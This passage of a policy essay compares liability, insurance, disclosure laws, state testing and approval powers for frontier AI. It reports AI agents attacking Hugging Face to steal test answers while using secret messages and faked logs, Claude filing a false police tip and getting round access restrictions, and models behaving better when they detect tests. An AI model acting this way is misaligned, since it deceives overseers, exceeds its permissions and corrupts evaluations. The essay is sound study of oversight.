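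Regulation does well in this example because the disaster is so large. If the disaster would cost £50 billion, the precaution would be worth only £50 million, and requiring it would be wasteful even if the regulator were right about how well it works. Regulators can also require the wrong precaution, though their ignorance matters less when the company knows more but has no financial reason to act on it. The company's engineers might know of a different measure, also costing £100 million, that would cut the risk to 0.05% and so be worth £1.5 billion to society. A rule could make the company spend the money on the inferior precaution instead. But the company would not have paid for the better measure without the rule, because with £10 billion at stake, that measure is worth only £15 million to the company.

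The example also assumes that the company obeys. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, limits penalties to $1 million, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. A company would rather pay one such fine than spend £100 million. The draft bill in Congress would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million over a year, which would be enough to make obeying the less expensive choice. Fines have a major advantage over damages because the company pays them before the disaster, while it still has the money.

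### Strict liability and negligence

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks better liability law can overcome much of this. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argued that lawsuits should do more than fill gaps until regulation arrives. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Weil wants strict liability, under which the company pays however careful it was. American law already applies strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger.

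He mainly argues that some AI failures have no known precaution. If nobody could have predicted what a model did, the victim cannot point to a step that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent, just as a drug company is at fault if it sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In the suits over suicides, developers have instead claimed that they took reasonable precautions.

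He also thinks strict liability works badly for the disasters that worry Weil. In his example, a developer with assets of $5 billion might cause $200 billion of damage, and can choose among three levels of safety. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected damages, for the developer | Cost plus expected damage, for society |
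|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4,000m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic regime because it costs the developer least, although the comprehensive regime would be best for society. Negligence can improve on that if courts regard the advanced regime as reasonable care. A developer that adopts the advanced regime then spends $50 million and owes nothing after a disaster, compared with a total of $60 million for the basic regime. On Ramakrishnan's own numbers, this incentive is too weak to get the developer to adopt the comprehensive regime, though he believes it would. A developer that took no precautions would expect to lose only $100 million, half of what comprehensive safety costs, so it would pay for comprehensive safety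 only if a requirement backed by a penalty made it do so.

Strict liability may also lead developers to withhold models that would save lives on balance. A model that finds flaws in software might help thousands of hospitals defend themselves, but its developer collects only part of that benefit and, under strict liability, has to pay for every attack that criminals carry out with the model. Under negligence law, a court can consider the benefits to others when deciding whether the release was reasonable.

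In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a model bill that tries to limit this cost. It would apply strict liability only to developers of the largest models, and only when a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or destroys property worth $1 billion. Smaller harms would stay under existing law. Developers who publish a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to shift the cost to their customers, the practice that troubled the Joint Committee on Human Rights. But its strictest liability would apply only to the events most likely to bankrupt the developer.

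### Making companies pay before the disaster

Because a developer bankrupted by a disaster could not fully compensate the victims, Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay before one happens. Courts would award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. For example, a model might escape its developer's control and shut down one clinic when it could as easily have shut down every hospital in the country. The court would make the developer compensate the clinic and also pay for the risk it had imposed on everyone else.

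The developer in the £1 trillion example has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a disaster, and could pay for almost none of the damage. It therefore imposes a risk on others worth about £2 billion a year, which it doesn't pay for. If it had two near misses a year, an award of £1 billion for each would charge it for that risk. A precaution that halved both the near misses and the chance of disaster would then save it £1 billion a year, so spending £100 million on the precaution would be worthwhile. But if a near miss came only once in five years, the award would have to be £10 billion, which is everything the company has. If one came only once in fifty years, the award would have to be £100 billion, and the company would go bankrupt with most of it unpaid.

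Weil concedes that his scheme can deter large incidents only when they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. An AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take control would produce no near misses for courts to punish. He also accepts, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that companies might learn to prevent small, embarrassing incidents without doing much about the catastrophic danger. He therefore wants courts to base damages on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one.

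To set punitive damages under this scheme, a court would need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Judges and juries are no better placed to make that estimate than a regulator, so the scheme loses much of liability's supposed advantage over regulation. It would also need new legislation in many places. Weil says American law greatly limits punitive damages, and English courts award them only in narrow circumstances.

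Extinction is the hardest risk to address through any kind of payment, because nobody would be left to sue. Insurance doesn't solve this, even though the company pays the premium beforehand, because insurers set premiums according to the claims they expect to pay, and nobody would make a claim after extinction. The premium would reflect the risk of a disaster that killed a million people but not the risk of one that killed everyone. Only a charge set deliberately by a court or public authority could include that risk, and an authority able to set the charge could also require the precaution directly.

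### What insurers have done

For disasters that leave survivors, compulsory insurance looks more promising. An insurer that would have to pay out £100 billion would expect to save £100 million a year from the precaution in the example, and could offer the developer a lower premium for taking it. Weil's proposals include an insurance requirement that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard's announcement of his talk (2026). Liability has to exist first, because a company that cannot be made to pay for harm has little to insure against. The Institute for Law & AI warns in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) that insurance probably won't work without liability.

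Insurers have been moving to exclude AI from their cover. A template that lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general business policies took effect on 1 January 2026, and more than 60 of them filed for AI exclusions that year. By April, state commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests, CSIS reports. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because of an accusation alone. In July the company that writes the standard templates confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

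Insurers normally rely on losses being independent of one another, as fires in Leeds and Bristol are. A fault in one widely used AI model could cause thousands of losses on the same day. Insurers also have little data on past losses from AI and can rarely see how a customer uses it.

Insurers have not withdrawn from AI risk completely. For now, ordinary policies can still cover bodily injury from faulty AI, which matters most for deaths. Insurers that have filed exclusions may not use them, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes an expectation that some insurers will charge extra for AI risk instead of excluding it. Specialist firms already sell AI cover, with limits of $25–50 million per customer. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, insures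 only customers whose systems pass an audit, with outside evaluations every quarter. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two leading insurance law scholars, expect fears about insurability to prove exaggerated. Cover in the billions, which GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates, would still be far below £100 billion.

Insurers do not always make their customers safer. According to CSIS, Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on security. The insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped to finance the criminals.

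### The nuclear model

The US Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would not cover nuclear power at a price the utilities could afford. Today each operator carries a first layer of private cover. If an accident costs more than that layer covers, all the operators contribute to a second layer, and the federal government backs both. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on the nuclear system. An industry report that CSIS cites outlines a version with about $500 million of private cover and a shared pool in the low tens of billions.

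A shared pool gives each company a reason to care whether its rivals are careful. But a pool of £30 billion would make the precaution in the example worth only £30 million to the industry, still less than it costs. Government money on top of the pool would help victims but would not give the industry more incentive to be careful, because taxpayers would bear the loss.

Reactors are also much easier to insure than AI. The United States has roughly a hundred, all in known places, so insurers know where an accident could happen. Nobody could map all the businesses that rely on a popular AI model. The nuclear liability scheme has also never replaced safety rules, since a federal regulator supervises every commercial reactor. Following the nuclear example for AI would therefore mean adopting both a liability scheme and safety rules.

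### Using both, and whether compliance should protect a company

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell showed that either regulation or liability can work better than the other, but that using both is generally best. Regulators make mistakes because they know too little, and liability falls short because companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay.

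Suppose a rule has forced the developer to take the £100 million precaution, leaving a 0.1% yearly chance of disaster. Its engineers notice a £1 million fix that would reduce the chance to 0.05%. No rule requires the fix, because regulators don't know about it. But it is worth £5 million to a company with £10 billion to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company enough reason to make it, and society gains £500 million. So even though rules are needed for the expensive precautions, liability can still secure cheap ones that only the developer knows about.

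Ramakrishnan now holds a similar view. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation of AI might be premature and that tort law, which covers most lawsuits over injury, should be used instead. By 2026 he had concluded that regulation before harm occurs was "urgently required", because highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and lawsuits discouraged companies from investigating them. He would also consider extra damages for developers who fail to investigate or disclose harm, and personal liability for directors who do not hire independent investigators before a catastrophe. According to Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas objects that it is too early to rely on existing tort law while the norms of AI are so new. The objection is fair, but legislators drafting safety rules have no more settled practice to go on than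 judges do.

Where safety rules and liability both apply, a company that followed the rules can usually still be found liable under the common law. Its compliance is evidence of reasonable care, but a careful company might have done more. A legislature can give compliance greater weight. Connecticut has authorised a pilot scheme, starting in July 2027, in which licensed private bodies verify AI systems and their findings count as evidence in court. A bill in Ohio would go much further by having courts presume that a verified company was not liable for the kind of harm the verifier had checked for. To overcome that presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or hidden a danger discovered later.

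Companies have a reasonable case for some protection. Without it, a developer that did everything the state asked could still face a ruinous claim, so it would have less reason to volunteer for inspection. But under Ohio's bill, the developer in the last example could leave out the £1 million fix and still expect to win in court if it had been honest with its verifier. CSIS also reports Weil's objection that companies which choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the verification scheme, funded the CSIS study, which answers that the state would license verifiers and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those conditions would stop staff from profiting through shares, but a strict verifier would still lose customers. A presumption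 as strong as Ohio's is safe only if the rules already require nearly everything a careful developer would do, and nobody yet knows how to write such rules for frontier AI.

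## How governments find out what a model can do

A government needs to know what frontier AI models can do in order to write or enforce safety rules for them. Almost all of that knowledge starts inside the companies that build the models. A government can make the companies disclose it, test the models itself, or rely on outside reviewers whom the companies let in, but a rule will not prevent a danger that all three methods miss.

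### What developers have to disclose

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes it as the first American state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law lets companies design their own precautions because they have much of the technical expertise, but requires them to publish the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better laws. Few people know this subject well, and one of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, while another has joined the California agency that receives the companies' disclosures.

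The law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do that many. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessments of models they use internally, normally every three months.

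According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company that commits to little in its framework is therefore less likely to violate it.

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth more than $1 billion. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. Because the threshold applies to a single incident, deaths that a chatbot contributes to one at a time don't meet the definition, however many there are. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and therefore most military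 use.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the weaker, amended version in March 2026. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They also matched the compute threshold to California's and dropped a separate test based on the cost of training, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. New York goes further than California in one respect. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will have the power to make detailed rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the state can adjust some duties without passing another law.

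The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this. Meta declined to sign it, but companies that do not sign must still obey the Act.

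| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Catastrophe | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | As in California | No fixed number; large-scale harm to health, safety, security or rights |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
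| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

A developer with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of $1.5 billion in the European Union, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. Their incident rules also differ. Under European law, one person's death can be a serious incident, and the Code gives a company ten days to report it.

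All three laws use computing power as a stand-in for danger, because a company can measure it before anyone tests the model. The California legislature acknowledged that smaller or less advanced models might one day pose catastrophic risks too. It told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

California has shown little sign of enforcing SB 53 so far. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's own framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company did not appear to have put them in place. The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in July. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's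 privacy committee, told a hearing in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The law exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests, and the emergency office does not have to publish even an anonymised digest until 2027. Secrecy makes sense for a report that explains how to break into a system, but it also prevents anyone outside government from checking whether a company that reported nothing had anything to report.

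In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute nevertheless argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Other states seem to agree. Illinois has passed a similar law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks in state and international rules. Bailey's argument is stronger for frameworks, which companies can revise as they learn, than for incident reports, for which the states have written narrow definitions into law.

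### Incidents that nobody had to report

About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Yet a senior official from California's emergency office told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how this could happen. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" using the same four categories. Three require actual harm: injury or death from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, injury or death from loss of control of a model, and a catastrophe itself. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

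OpenAI's agents may have met some of those conditions, but Arnold and Llerena doubt they met all of them. Somebody has to investigate to know whether an agent deceived its developer or whether an incident shows greater risk, but reports are supposed to tell the government what needs investigating. Even a legally required report can contain little detail, because it need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

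A much smaller incident, which tests the law in a different way, began on 18 July 2026, when Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form there saying that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Police learned of it 81 days later, when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

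None of the laws would have required a report. Nobody was hurt, so SB 53's first three categories do not apply. The fourth does not fit either, because Claude gave false information to the police, not to Anthropic, and a single spam tip hardly raises the risk of catastrophe. It is also unclear whether Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, took enough computation to count as a frontier model. New York's law uses the same categories and was not yet in force. European law counts an incident as serious only if it has serious consequences, and this one had almost no consequences.

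The laws arguably worked, since a regulator sent every piece of spam would soon stop reading, but the tip was one of several unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed together on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, and getting round restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. Most cases involved what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. A regulator would want to know about that tendency before someone gives such a model control of hospital equipment, and a pattern of harmless cases is the safest way to learn about it.

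Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose a safety or security failure. Most reports could be brief, and companies could combine the less urgent ones into periodic summaries. The Philadelphia tip would probably meet that standard and appear as one line in a summary. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed.

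A wider definition would still leave a problem with deadlines. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that one has occurred, according to the governor's memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In July, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found unauthorised intrusions dating back to April, at least twelve weeks before any deadline could have started.

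A company that rarely checks its records will rarely find anything it has to report, which gives it a reason not to check. Ramakrishnan found that liability law creates the same perverse incentive. The remedy for both is to require companies to check, for example by reviewing a set share of their agents' transcripts within a set time.

The reporting duty in the EU's AI Act also depends entirely on how "serious incident" is defined, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so it comes closer than the American laws to covering an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It is less clear how far the duty applies to a model that its developer has not yet put on the European market.

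Employees can also tell the state what a company leaves out. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

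### Testing by the state

A public body that tests a model itself does not have to take the developer's word for the result. Britain set up the first such body for advanced AI in 2023, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its founding paper, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists four things to examine:

- abilities that would help an attacker, such as skill in hacking or in biological or chemical science
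- effects on society, including psychological harm and manipulation
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or copying itself to other machines.

The government argued that the state has to do some of this testing because it requires secret knowledge. A company cannot easily find out whether its model would improve on terrorists' known methods, since it does not know what the security services know. Matt Clifford made this argument to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in November 2023, a week after the Bletchley Park summit. He also warned that competition would shorten companies' own tests. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no significant rival, but every further month of testing would now delay a product's release.

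Clifford said that under the testing agreement nine companies made at the summit, governments should at least be able to test a model in whatever form the public will get it. If users will only chat with the model, testers only need to chat with it. If users will be able to fine-tune it, testers need to fine-tune it too, because fine-tuning can remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. If the developer plans to publish the weights, testers need the full model. AISI's agreements also kept its inputs, such as questions about weapons, from being used to train future versions of a model.

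Those terms would not have exposed the danger that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that its public products use to block risky hacking, and one of the models was unreleased. A government tester using the public version would have examined a different system from the one that escaped.

AISI's published results show why testing is useful even without legal force. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had found ways to override the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time its experts needed to do so rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. It had also tested the first model able to complete hacking tasks that normally require a human expert with ten years' experience. A minister can act on such findings, for example by warning hospitals to patch their software sooner.

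According to its founding paper, AISI will not designate any system as safe, because evaluations may not reveal the full extent of a model's abilities or show that its safeguards work. The paper also states that AISI "is not a regulator" and has no responsibility for release decisions.

Withholding government certificates also makes practical sense, because a company could advertise one, or cite it in court as proof of reasonable care, even if the tests had covered only a few dangers over a few weeks. Without certificates, responsibility stays with the developer. The drawback is that a company can still release a model after AISI finds a serious danger and reports it to the company. Several current bills would let a public authority block such a release.

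AISI also has to stay on good terms with the companies it examines, since they can refuse it access. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), published in the political magazine The House, describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. If it became an enforcer, it could insist on access, but engineers might then tell it less than they tell a trusted research partner. The power to insist seems worth that loss, because companies are least likely to be candid voluntarily when they have something serious to hide.

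The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, has also tested companies' models by voluntary agreement. It doesn't need an agreement to test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. In 2025 it found that when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

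In a June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed strengthening CAISI and replacing state laws with a single federal one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The European Commission already has stronger powers than either testing body. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from developers and, if those are not enough, order access to a model and evaluate it.

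### Reviewers from outside

Much of what the public has learned about recent incidents comes from independent researchers, especially METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. These reviewers see what companies choose to show them. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. In their report, they explained the agents' behaviour in detail, including secret messages and faked activity logs, but they could not establish whether managers had ignored warnings.

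Anthropic publishes a regular report on the risks its models pose, and METR reviewed two parts of the August 2026 edition. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the risk that a model would pursue its own goals. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not inspect the company's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored the review, but it removed nothing.

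METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but for different reasons. METR relied mainly on the models' limited abilities, which will not remain reassuring as the models improve, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. It found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version of the report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. From these, Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so a legislator who had read only the public version would have been too optimistic.

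The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 5 November. METR had far more access this time, including to extensive private data. The review covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that people cannot keep up with the results. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

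In a companion assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether a conclusion depended significantly on the missing material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly how much it matters, but they cannot check the reasoning.

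Anthropic's excuse has some merit. If the danger is that AI research will accelerate beyond anyone's control, publishing a method for accelerating it would increase that danger. But that is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, not from the government. SB 53 handles this poorly because it lets companies redact trade secrets and sensitive security information from the documents they publish without requiring them to send the full versions to the government. Companies only have to keep those versions for five years.

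Access is improving. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). But it can still end the arrangement, and no law requires less willing developers to do the same. Reviewers who may want to return next year also have some reason to be tactful.

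### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every thousand uses. Testers who run 1,000 independent trials have a 37% chance of never seeing it, because 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.37. More generally, after *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about

3 ÷ *n*.

The formula comes from finding the failure rate at which *n* clean trials would still have a 5% chance of happening. To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million clean trials. If people used that model a billion times a day, it could still fail up to a thousand times a day.

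Those figures are also valid only if the trials resemble real use, and they often don't. For example, an attacker keeps looking for the one wording that works. Nobody can run three million trials of a task that takes an agent days.

A model that completes a hard task clearly has the ability, but one that fails may have been given poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what it could do. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, and METR could not establish a limit without more tasks that were hard enough. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the past trend and on information from Anthropic. A regulator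 enforcing a rule against some ability would have had the same problem and depended on the developer to help solve it.

If a model behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested, three million clean trials are no more informative than three. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations, and says that models may be aware of evaluations more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when developers train a model to score well on tests of good behaviour, it is hard to tell whether they have changed its aims or only taught it to pass. She thinks that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. Reviewers of that risk have nothing comparable to the accounting standards that financial auditors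 use.

Defenders of testing can reply that other inspectors also work with samples. A food inspector does not open every tin, and an accountant checks only some invoices, yet few people would abolish either job. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands proof before accepting any test. Catching half the dangerous models is much better than catching none, and the chance of inspection makes companies more careful with the models that nobody inspects.

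The comparison is weaker when a product can respond to being inspected, which tinned food cannot. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution while the test was running. Researchers exposed the fraud by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software deliberately, so investigators could find the code and the people responsible. A model might learn in training to behave better during tests without anyone intending it.

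The AI equivalent of measuring on the road is examining records of what models do in ordinary work. Anthropic found its July intrusions by rereading transcripts long after the tests had finished. Records of ordinary work contain customers' private business, so inspectors would need strict limits on what they could read and keep. Records of a company's own tests and internal use raise fewer privacy problems, and they cover the stage at which the worst known incidents began. Neither AISI nor California's emergency office has the power to demand them.

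## Powers to approve, halt or prohibit AI systems

Testing AI systems protects people only if someone can act on the results. AISI has no authority over releases, but several bills in the US Congress would give a public authority the final decision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Ted Lieu's "kill switch" bill deals only with emergencies. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw an entire class of systems.

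| Proposal | Who examines or decides | Test | Stage | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers examine; government decides | Danger, with no binding federal safety standards | Release | Government can block the model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers examine; government decides | Government approval | Before release | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; Commerce Secretary decides | Government safety standards; unacceptable danger | Before internal or external deployment | Blocked release, civil penalties |
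| Kill switch bill | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies | Any time a model is running | Order to shut down |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new cabinet-level agency | Human-level ability, or the power to disempower humanity | Development and deployment | Destruction of the system, up to 20 years in prison |

A developer seeking approval has the burden of proving that its model is acceptable, while an authority ordering a halt has to prove that the model is dangerous. If evidence is missing, a regulator can therefore keep a model off the market but can't remove one already on it. After METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, a regulator could have refused to approve the models for lack of evidence and yet had no grounds to halt them.

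### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system for advanced models. Independent organisations would examine the models, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. Schiff had called "truly independent monitors" within AI companies among the most promising ideas he had heard in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The monitors' independence would depend largely on who chooses and pays them. If the developers do, Weil's objection to Ohio's verifiers also applies.

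The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators work inside the companies and test each model before its developer used it internally, as well as before release. ARI (2026), a campaign group, made a similar demand in a letter to the Senate that many other organisations signed. Testing before internal use matters because refusing to approve a release leaves the model inside the company, where staff can go on using it. Even the SAFE AI Act might have missed the agents that hacked Hugging Face, unless its final text treats a test like OpenAI's as a form of deployment.

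The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Without binding safety standards, a developer can't easily tell in advance what would get its model blocked, and an official who blocks one has no agreed standard to cite. An earlier draft bill tried to supply one. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the bill defined "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

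The United States has something close to an approval system for AI models, though no law authorises it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 ruled out mandatory licensing but provided for a government benchmark to measure when a model has become dangerous. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a licensing system would need such a benchmark. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events and calls the arrangement voluntary "in name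 only".

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to a president deciding alone and in secret, since he could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. The White House finalised a framework for testing models in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear which models the framework covers.

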